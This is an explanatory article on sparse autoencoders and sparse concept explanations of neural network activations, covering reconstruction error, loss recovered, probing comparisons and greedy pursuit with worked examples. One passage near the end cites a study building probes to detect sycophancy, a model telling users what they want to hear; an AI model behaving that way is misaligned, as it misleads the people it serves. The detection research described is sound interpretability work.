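# The trade-off between interpretability and performance in sparse explanations of model representations

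## What a sparse explanation is and what is traded against what

A sparse explanation of a neural network's internal state restates that state as a short weighted list of named items. While a network processes an image or a word, each of its layers holds a vector of numbers, called the activation (or representation). A person can't interpret several hundred or several thousand bare numbers, but can understand a list such as "bird, striped wing". Such a list nearly always omits some of the information in the vector. The trade-off between interpretability and performance concerns how much is omitted, and whether the omission leaves the reader with a less complete picture of the network or gives the user worse answers.

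*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea behind sparse explanations to work by Olshausen and Field in 1996 and 1997. They explained the responses of cells in the mammalian visual cortex by sparse coding, which represents each signal with a few active elements from a large set. Interpretability researchers apply the same idea to artificial networks because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. The usual account of this, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and can do so because only a few features are present at any one time.

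### An activation written with two items, then with one

A sparse explanation needs a dictionary, which is a set of directions (vectors with the same dimension as the activation), each ideally with a meaning. The explanation is a sparse code, which assigns a weight to each direction, with almost all weights zero. The reconstruction is the weighted sum of the directions, and the remainder is the difference between the activation and the reconstruction.

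Suppose that an image classifier holds the activation (5, 3, 2, 2), and that the dictionary contains "bird" = (½, ½, ½, ½) and "striped wing" = (½, ½, −½, −½). Both directions have length one and they stand at right angles, so the best weight for each is its dot product with the activation: 6 for "bird" and 2 for "striped wing". The reconstruction is

$$6\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12) + 2\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12) = (4, 4, 2, 2)$$

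and the remainder is (1, −1, 0, 0). The squared length of the remainder (the sum of its squared entries) is 2, against 42 for the activation, so the two items leave out about 5%. With "bird" alone the reconstruction is (3, 3, 3, 3) and the remainder (2, 0, −1, −1), with a squared length of 6. The shorter explanation leaves out about 14%.

As long as the dictionary stays the same, the best explanation with more items never leaves a larger remainder than the best one with fewer, since the extra weights can be zero. Changing the dictionary removes that guarantee. If we add a third entry, "bird with striped wings", that points along (4, 4, 2, 2), this item alone leaves the same small remainder as the other two together. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with an entry for every possible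 activation. Such a dictionary could reconstruct each activation perfectly from one item, but we would learn nothing about how the network organises its information. A low item count therefore means little unless we know the dictionary's size and what its entries mean.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the dictionary

In the example the directions were simply given. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns them from a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into $n$ feature strengths $z$, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, and its decoder turns those strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$. In the notation of Gao and colleagues:

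$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores the activation against every feature, and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back at the end, while $b_{\text{enc}}$ raises or lowers the score that each feature needs in order to become active. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

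$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared length of the remainder. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and usually a larger remainder.

The researcher would ideally limit the number of non-zero entries in $z$, called L0. Minimising that count directly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) presents the sum of strengths (the L1 penalty) as the classical tractable substitute. Because the L1 penalty depends on how strong each feature is, as well as whether it is present, it pulls every active weight below its best value, an effect called shrinkage. When the directions have unit length and are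 at right angles, the optimum lowers each weight by exactly $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero. In the bird example, $\lambda = 4$ removes "striped wing" (2 becomes 0) but also cuts "bird" from 6 to 4. The explanation now has one item, as intended, but the squared remainder is 10, whereas it would be 6 with "bird" at its proper weight.

The other way to set sparsity is to fix the number of items. In a TopK autoencoder, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. With $k = 1$, the example keeps "bird" at its full weight of 6. TopK also lets the researcher choose the sparsity level directly, whereas with a penalty the researcher has to train the SAE, measure the average L0 and adjust $\lambda$ until L0 reaches the target. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU design at the same sparsity,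 and that the gap grew with scale. The drawback is that a fixed $k$ gives a simple input as many items as a complex one. Both designs remain in use. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for example, compares five SAE variants, including TopK and the ReLU design with its penalty.

A sparse explanation uses a small fraction of the dictionary's features, but the list can still be long for a person to read. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs, gives 20 to 200 active features per input as the typical range, in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 entries.

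### Learned features, vocabulary tokens and human concepts

SAE features have no names, so a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and proposes one. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats such a name as a hypothesis about the feature, often one that is hard to check. The features are also not unique. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) points out that many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or initialisation can produce very different ones. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the features are the right ones. Heap and colleagues also found that, in many settings, SAEs trained on networks with random weights had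 reconstruction and explanation scores similar to those of SAEs for trained networks.

Explanations built from vocabulary tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes, don't need the naming step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns one direction (a "J-lens vector") to each token and approximates an activation by a non-negative combination of usually no more than 25 of these vectors. The paper calls the choice of $k$ "somewhat arbitrary". The restriction to single tokens limits what these explanations can express, because many concepts have no one-token name.

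Human concepts can also come from a list that researchers draw up beforehand. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, did this for CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared vector space. Their list contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, and they recommend using roughly 10 to 30 of these per explanation. They allow only positive weights, reasoning that the opposite of "tiger" has no clear meaning. A prepared list can lack concepts that a task needs. Many classes in the ImageNet image dataset are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, which common one- or two-word phrases describe badly, and accuracy rose significantly when the researchers added the class names to the list.

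The mathematics is much the same in each case, and Rocchi and colleagues write it as $A \approx ZD$, where each row of $A$ is one activation, $D$ is the dictionary and each row of $Z$ is one sparse code. The bird example is a single row. An SAE learns $D$ and $Z$ together to reduce the remainder, while SpLiCE fixes $D$ in advance and solves only for $Z$. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. It typically learns directions whose scores agree with concept labels. The items in a human-made dictionary are easier to name, but a learned dictionary usually fits the activations more closely, so the choice of items settles part of the trade-off before anyone decides how many to use.

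### Four counts that share one name

"The explanation uses five concepts" can refer to at least four different quantities.

- Items active on one input: the $k$ or L0 of the equations above.
- Items used by one class. A bird classifier may consult one handful of concepts for gulls and another for sparrows. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced a measure for this, the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts that the model uses to predict a class.
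- Items used by the whole model: the dictionary, or the part of it that the model ever draws on. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, for GPT-4, has 16 million features. De Santis and colleagues needed 278 concepts for a collection of 200 bird species.
- Words in a written explanation. "Clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", a concept in a skin-lesion classifier by De Santis and colleagues, is one item and four words. Free-text methods, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce whole paragraphs and draw on no fixed dictionary, so words are the only thing left to count.

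Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs fell when they raised either the number of active features or the size of the dictionary. These two numbers can change separately, so the dictionary can grow while each input is still explained with the same number of features.

Limiting one count can unintentionally limit another. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a model with three classes and an NEC of five, which can use at most 15 concepts in total. They object that a class may need many concepts even when each of its images needs only a few. Pineapples in ImageNet, for instance, may be peeled or still growing in a field. Their alternative, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), is calculated for each decision and then averaged. It multiplies each concept's score by its weight for the class, ranks the results by absolute size, and counts how many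 concepts it takes to reach a chosen share of the total, 95% in their experiments. An NCC of five means that five concepts on average account for at least 95% of a decision, and it doesn't limit the size of the dictionary. NCC also differs slightly from a count of active concepts, since a concept can be active and contribute almost nothing.

### Predicting from an explanation and describing a model

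Suppose the classifier's last step outputs "woodpecker" whenever the first number exceeds the third by more than 1. For the earlier activation (5, 3, 2, 2), the difference is 3, so the output is "woodpecker". If the last step uses the two-item reconstruction (4, 4, 2, 2) instead, the difference is 2 and the output is still "woodpecker". With the one-item reconstruction (3, 3, 3, 3), the difference is 0 and the classifier misidentifies the bird.

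A model that predicts from its explanation can lose accuracy this way, because information the code omits cannot affect the answer. Whether the omission matters depends on the task. If the last step had used only the sum of the four numbers, which is 12 in all three versions, dropping "striped wing" would not have changed the answer.

Now suppose we leave the classifier unchanged and use the code only to describe it. The last step still takes (5, 3, 2, 2) as input and outputs "woodpecker", whether the explanation has two items, one or none. Only the description gets worse as items are removed. "Bird" is true of the activation, but it doesn't indicate why the model chose a woodpecker over any other bird.

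De Santis and colleagues' original network classifies 76.15% of ImageNet images correctly. Their version that decides from named concepts reaches 72.18% at an NCC of five, and averages 73.64% over six levels from five to 30. In this case, shortening the explanation lowers accuracy. In exchange, the reader can see the last step of the decision in full, because the class depends only on the concept scores, although the computation that produces those scores remains opaque.

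The token-based method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes activations rather than replacing them. Its token combinations never capture more than 10% of an activation's variance. Replacing the activation with them would discard at least 90% of the variance, but describing it with them leaves the model's performance unchanged because the model still computes with the full vector. However, a reader who took the list of tokens for the whole state would be badly misled.

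SpLiCE's sparse concept lists can either replace CLIP's vectors or simply describe them. On photographs of faces, CLIP identifies gender with 98% accuracy and the presence of glasses with 91%. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced CLIP's vectors with the sparse versions, accuracy fell to 97% and 88%. Someone who only reads the concept list and lets CLIP do the classifying keeps the 98% and 91%, however short the list. In the same experiments, how much the sparse versions lost depended on the measure. Judged by the angle between the original and rebuilt vectors, the 15,000-word dictionary was often no better than a random one, even though it did far better at classification. Bhalla and colleagues believe that CLIP's vectors also carry content unrelated to the meaning of the image, which words cannot capture and these tasks do not need. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone do not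 establish it.

Researchers sometimes run a language model on the reconstruction only to test the explanation, then return the model to its full activations. They grade the explanation by the loss recovered, which is the share of the model's predictive ability that survives the swap. A good grade is only partial evidence of a good explanation. Karvonen and colleagues regard the curve of fidelity against sparsity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, because small gains on it do not reliably bring better features or better results in practical use.

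## Measuring the accuracy lost when features are removed

To measure the accuracy lost with a shorter explanation, researchers run the model with that explanation in place of its original representation. For language models, they use a five-step substitution test.

1. Choose a layer and build explanations of its activations at several sparsity levels, for example with 20, 40, 80 and 160 active features.
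2. Run the unaltered model on text that the SAE did not see in training, and record the loss. The loss here is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
3. Run the model again on the same text, but replace each activation at the chosen layer with its reconstruction. The later layers keep their weights and compute from whatever the explanation preserved.
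4. Record the new loss and, if the text poses a task with right answers, the task accuracy.
5. Repeat this for every sparsity level and plot the results against k.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs the test on 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens each. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing every new SAE design at several sparsity levels between 20 and 200 active features, alongside comparable older designs. Many scores rise or fall with sparsity alone, so a comparison at one level can make an SAE look better just because it is denser.

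A researcher can train a separate SAE for each sparsity level, or train one and keep fewer of its features at test time. The two methods may not give the same curve. Gao and colleagues found a regular relation between reconstruction error and the loss in the substitution test across SAEs with the same L0, but this relation could break down when they changed k, the number of features kept, after training.

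### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance compares the activations with their reconstructions and ignores what the model does with them:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the dataset. An SAE that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

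Loss recovered uses the results of the substitution test. In the notation of Karvonen and colleagues it is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unaltered model, $H^*$ is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is a vector of zeros (zero ablation). *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes the same quantity as

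$$1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

This form shows more clearly that the score divides the harm from the reconstruction by the harm from zeroing, so every SAE scores better when zeroing does more harm.

Suppose the unaltered model has a loss of 2.4, zeroing the activations raises it to 10, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction gives 2.6. Loss recovered is (2.6 − 10)/(2.4 − 10), or 97.4%. However, the model's perplexity has risen 22%, from 11.0 to 13.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A much worse SAE with a loss of 4 would still recover 79%, although perplexity would be about five times that of the original model.

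Zeroing is a weak baseline because it deletes everything the earlier layers have computed and gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. If replacing the activation with its average instead gave a loss of 5, the same two SAEs would recover 92% and 38%, even though their reconstructions hadn't changed.

When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from their largest SAE, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer to report this compute equivalent, which is easier to interpret but requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that model family.

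The zero baseline is still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) both report loss recovered relative to it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* also reports the increase in loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the substitution. KL divergence measures how much the whole distribution over next tokens has changed, so it reflects changes that average loss can miss, such as when the model gets better on some tokens and worse on others.

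An SAE can get good substitution scores with a dictionary that is close to random, so even a better baseline would not show that it had learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had some parameters frozen at random values. Freezing the encoder or the decoder made the loss and KL divergence only modestly worse. SAEs with a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes did better.

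The part of an activation that an SAE leaves out contains information the model uses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides this remainder into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. In SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 9B, adding either part back to the reconstruction lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

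### How error and loss change with k

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs, measured as one minus the explained variance, for a dictionary of $n$ features with $k$ active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

With the fitted constants and a dictionary of one million features, the formula gives an error of approximately $0.48\,k^{-0.32} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$, where k is the number of active features. The error is about 0.47 at k = 8, 0.36 at k = 32 and 0.28 at k = 128, so the first quadrupling of k reduces it by 0.11 and the second by 0.08. The second term doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary, so according to this fit, a larger dictionary could not reduce the error at k = 32 below about 0.20. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activation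 vector.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, shows that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to the model's loss. Its SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B cover every layer, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and target L0 values of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, doubling L0 had little effect on explained variance but generally brought the model's loss closer to the original. Explained variance alone would therefore understate the value of the extra 80 active features. Each dictionary size has only two sparsity levels, so the comparison shows the direction of the change but not the shape of the curve relating L0 to loss.

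The accuracy lost also depends on where in the network SAE reconstructions replace the original activations. He and colleagues placed SAEs on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) and on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. The model generally lost less performance with reconstructions of the residual stream and MLP outputs than with those of attention outputs. For the residual stream and MLP outputs, the model kept most of its performance when the replacement was in the first two layers, lost noticeably more in the next few, and lost gradually less in deeper layers. He and colleagues suggest that the layers with larger losses are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more strongly, but they did not test this explanation. For attention outputs, the larger dictionary gave less stable results than the smaller one at the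 same L0, so a larger dictionary does not always compensate for using few active features.

### Why a small omission can cost a whole task

Reconstruction error can be low even when a sparse explanation drops a small component that a task depends on, because the error counts each component by its squared size. Suppose an activation consists of "bird" with weight 10, "outdoors" with weight 6 and "striped wing" with weight 1, along three orthogonal directions. The classifier's last step outputs "woodpecker" if the weight of "striped wing" exceeds 0.5. TopK coding with k = 2 keeps the two largest weights and drops "striped wing". The squared error is 1 out of a total of 137, less than 1%, but the classifier can no longer recognise any woodpecker with an activation like this.

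An L1 penalty with λ = 2 has the same effect on the answer. It lowers every weight by 1, leaving 9, 5 and 0. The squared remainder is now 3, and two thirds of it comes from shrinking the two weights that stay above zero. Neither method uses information about the task, so neither gives "striped wing" priority over a larger component that the classifier ignores.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, work out which kinds of information this process favours. They consider a model that writes out its reasoning, and divide its activation into a stable cue and a variable part:

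$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents something that recurs in such text, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning. It is spread randomly and evenly over $m$ further directions and has an expected squared length of 1. All the directions are orthogonal and in the dictionary, so missing entries cause no loss.

Under an L1 penalty, their first lemma gives the cue a weight of $\max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0)$. This is the shrinkage effect again, also called soft thresholding. The same subtraction applies to each of the $m$ small weights in the variable part, whose typical size is only $b/\sqrt{m}$. Ma and colleagues show that the expected squared length that survives there is at most

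$$b^2 \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

When $a = b = 1$, the cue and the variable part are equally large overall. If λ = 0.1, the cue keeps a weight of 0.95, while the variable part keeps at most 14% of its squared length with 1,000 directions and less than a millionth with 10,000.

TopK coding avoids the shrinkage but has a similar preference. By the second lemma, the cue keeps its full weight $a$ whenever $a^2$ is at least as large as the k-th largest squared weight in the variable part. With equally large parts and 1,000 directions, the chance that it fails to do so is negligible. The share of the variable part that TopK keeps is on average at most

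$$\frac{k}{m}\,\big(2\ln(2m) + 2\big)$$

At k = 32, the share kept is 55% with 1,000 directions and 7% with 10,000. To keep a constant share of something spread over many directions, k has to grow almost in proportion to the number of directions.

A task that depends on the recurring word would therefore lose much less accuracy under a sparse code than one that depends on how the reasoning proceeds. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this result holds for an idealised code, not for a trained SAE. A trained SAE might give a frequent combination of directions its own feature, so the combination would count as one item. Their experiments are consistent with the theory but do not prove it. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. Between 45% and 90% of these features also became active when the researchers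 inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning.

### Equal error and equal sparsity, but different tasks preserved

Two explanations can have the same reconstruction error and L0 but preserve different tasks. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* with a two-dimensional example. Two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One code reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both codes use one active feature per input and have a total squared error of 0.25.

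We train a ridge regression probe, a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights, to output 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. With the penalty in Deshpande's illustration, the probe predicts 0.50 for the first input when trained on the original activations. When retrained on the reconstructions, it predicts 0.69 with the first code and still 0.50 with the second. If the probe is instead trained to pick out the second input, the results for the two codes are swapped. The proof shows that error and L0 together do not determine which predictions will change. A changed prediction is not necessarily worse, since 0.69 is closer than 0.50 to the target of 1.

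To test whether this freedom matters in practice, Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 features and about 32 active per token. The two SAEs in a pair had the same starting weights and training data. One was trained to minimise reconstruction error, and the other was also penalised for changing the predictions of retrained linear probes. Their reconstruction errors differed by less than 0.4%, but the penalised SAE distorted the probes' predictions 10.6% to 11.4% less. It was clearly better on 67% to 69% of randomly chosen prediction targets and clearly worse on about 9% to 10%.

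The same SAEs then did worse on a task for the model itself, whose later layers cannot be retrained to suit the reconstruction. GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, which the unaltered model does on 99.66% of the prompts. Its accuracy was between 0.9 and 2.4 percentage points lower with the probe-preserving reconstructions than with the ordinary ones, although the probe-preserving ones changed its predictions slightly less on general text. Averages over general text can therefore hide a loss on a particular task. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to others, but the two-dimensional proof doesn't depend on them.

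### Reconstruction and classification in medical images

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) compared reconstruction with task accuracy in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They used 909,873 two-dimensional CT and MRI images and two image models, BiomedParse (developed for biomedical images) and DINOv3 (a general-purpose model). For each model, they trained SAEs in 32 configurations, combining four families of dictionary sizes with eight sparsity patterns. They then tested how well classifiers could identify anatomy from the sparse features.

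The measure was ROC-AUC (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The full activations reached an AUC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. The best sparse configurations recovered 90.2% and 93.0% of these AUCs. Ten features alone recovered 87.8% and 82.4%.

These percentages appear to be plain ratios of AUC. If so, random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, would recover 55% of BiomedParse's performance. Measured from 0.5 instead of zero, the best configurations keep about 78% and 84% of the full activations' above-chance performance, and ten features keep about 73% and 61%. Ten features still carry much of the anatomical information, but the loss is larger than the published percentages suggest.

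Reconstruction quality predicted these results poorly. The SAEs explained 89% to 94% of the variance in BiomedParse's activations and only 65% to 84% in DINOv3's, yet classification from DINOv3's features was better. Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. These explained 59% to 92% of the variance, and the best matched the SAEs for the trained model, but the AUC was only 0.606 to 0.651. This control shows that high explained variance is not evidence that an explanation contains anything useful. It doesn't measure how much the SAE itself discards, because a random network has little anatomical information to preserve.

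### What the proposed certificate guarantees

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, try to turn the substitution test into a guarantee. Their method first runs a calibration text through the model and collects every feature that is ever among the k strongest. It then runs the model on reconstructions that use only this pool. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound holds for the original model's expected loss $R(M)$ on new text:

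$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \Delta\,\frac{2\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)}}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

The term $\hat{R}(h)$ is the measured loss when the model runs on the pooled reconstructions, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average gap between the original loss and the loss under ordinary substitution. The share of new sequences that need a feature outside the pool is $\hat{\eta}$. The last term allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of test sequences $N$ grows, and Δ is the width of the range in which the loss can lie. (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution to keep that range finite.)

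The SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly from the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The table gives the results for SAEs at eight layers of Llama-3-8B, with 64 features kept per token. The original model's loss was 5.29 bits. The sample sizes in the last column are for a stricter version of the bound, which holds for every possible pool of the same size at once.

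| Layer | Loss on reconstructions (bits) | Same most likely next token as the original | Test sequences needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | never passes |
| 8 | 15.15 | 0.0% | never passes |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | never passes |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | never passes |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 150,000 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 10,000 |

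At layers 4 to 16, the measured errors alone put the bound above 16.97 bits, so no amount of test data would lower it enough to pass. But passing guarantees little. The SAE at layer 20 passes, although the model running on its reconstructions has the same most likely next token as the original only 36% of the time. Even at layer 30, the two models' top predictions differ on a third of tokens. As with loss recovered, the problem is that the baseline is very weak, in this case uniform guessing.

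Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that testing the original model directly bounds its loss more tightly than the certificate does. At layer 30's sample size, the direct test gives a bound of 5.50 bits, compared with 7.92 through the SAE. They use the SAE to find out whether its reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour to support any bound at all. The certificate doesn't establish whether the features are named correctly or cause the model's behaviour. It is probably most useful for rejecting SAEs, since one that fails is clearly unfit to stand in for the model.

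In a further experiment, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed the error through the network and found two causes for the poor results at early layers. Early reconstructions were already less faithful after one or two layers, and later layers then amplified the difference. Early layers are not always the hardest, since GPT-2 small showed much less variation between layers and the Qwen3 SAEs of He and colleagues did well in the first two. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also applied their own limit of 64 features to other researchers' SAEs, some of which may have been trained with a different rule for choosing active features. This may have made some reconstructions worse than necessary.

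### SAE probes against dense probes

A probe can also measure the loss directly, by comparing how accurately a label can be predicted from a few features and from the full activation. The choice of comparison matters here too. Gao and colleagues tested 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting sentiment, and found that the best single SAE feature predicted the answer substantially better than the best single number in the activation. But someone who only wants accurate predictions would use a dense probe, which takes all the numbers in the activation at once.

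Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made that comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines or basketball players. They passed Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each prompt through an SAE. They then ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or top 128. This is the number of features the probe can use over the whole task, which is separate from the SAE's L0. Raising either the number of features or the L0 improved the average AUC, while dictionary size mattered little.

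The dense alternatives were logistic regression and four other standard methods, including a small neural network. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the dense probes alone and then from the dense and SAE probes together. They picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance on the test data was slightly lower than with dense probes alone.

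Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes with plenty of balanced data, where they did not expect SAEs to help. An SAE calculates its features from the activation, so the features can't contain information that the activation lacks. An SAE probe can only gain an advantage by making the relevant information easier to find, which should matter most when examples are few or misleading. To test this, the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions.

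Probes built on the selected features did worse than dense logistic regression when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance when they were in another language or used cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Some of the selected features were plainly irrelevant. In a probe for the phrase "living room", one of the eight strongest features was described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments".

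Later work has mostly confirmed the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. Dense probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE, so the SAEs failed to isolate information that was present in the activations. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that when probes could use five features, SAEs with partly frozen random weights trailed fully trained ones by only 3% to 8%, so success with a small group of features is weak evidence that training found the right ones.

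Other researchers have reported that SAE features work well for classification. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that these results need not contradict those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because the experiments differ in their selected features, classifiers, baselines and methods of combining information from several tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes that pooled features over a whole text at first seemed to have an advantage, but much of it disappeared once the dense probes could also use all the tokens. The survey warns against attributing every disagreement to pooling, since no study has isolated the cause.

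Some researchers accept lower accuracy because an SAE probe is easier to inspect. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained an SAE probe and a dense probe to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The SAE probe was less accurate, but it put nearly all its weight on a handful of features, while the dense probe spread its weight over thousands of numbers with no clear peaks. The researchers could therefore use the SAE probe to locate the neurons involved. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple dense methods could match several of the other practical benefits claimed for SAE probes, such as finding mislabelled data and spurious correlations.

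## Explaining a representation with a limited number of words

To explain an activation with words from a dictionary, we choose a few words, and a weight for each, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the activation. We can't try every combination, because SpLiCE's dictionary of 15,000 words and phrases allows about 10³⁵ lists of ten.

### Choosing the words by greedy pursuit

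Greedy pursuit avoids this search by adding one word at a time.

1. Start with an empty list and treat the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every word's vector (all of length one), and add the word with the highest result to the list.
3. Refit the weights of all the words on the list together, so that their weighted sum is as close as possible to the activation. If the explanation allows only positive weights, keep them at zero or above.
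4. Subtract this sum from the activation to get the new remainder.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list has k words.

Suppose an image has the activation (6, 1, 2), and the dictionary contains "bird" = (1, 0, 0), "gull" = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "sea" = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot products are 6, 5.4 and 5.2, so "bird" is chosen first, with a weight of 6. The remainder is (0, 1, 2), with a squared length of 5, compared with 41 for the activation. The dot products with this remainder are 0 for "bird", 0.6 for "gull" and 1.6 for "sea", so the second word is "sea". "Gull" had a higher dot product with the original activation, but "bird" already accounts for most of what "gull" matched.

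Refitting then gives "bird" a weight of 4.5 and "sea" a weight of 2.5. The squared remainder is 1, or about 2% of the activation. The two words with the highest initial scores, "bird" and "gull", would have left about 10%. Without refitting, "bird" would have kept its weight of 6, "sea" would have received 1.6, and the squared remainder would have been 2.44. The weight of "bird" fell from 6 to 4.5 only because "sea" was added, so a word's weight depends on the other words in the explanation.

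Greedy pursuit never removes a word it has chosen, so an early choice can make the final explanation worse. If an activation is the exact sum of two words' vectors, but a third word's vector lies almost halfway between them, the third can have the highest dot product with the activation and be chosen first. The two-word explanation then leaves part of the activation unexplained, although the original two words would explain all of it.

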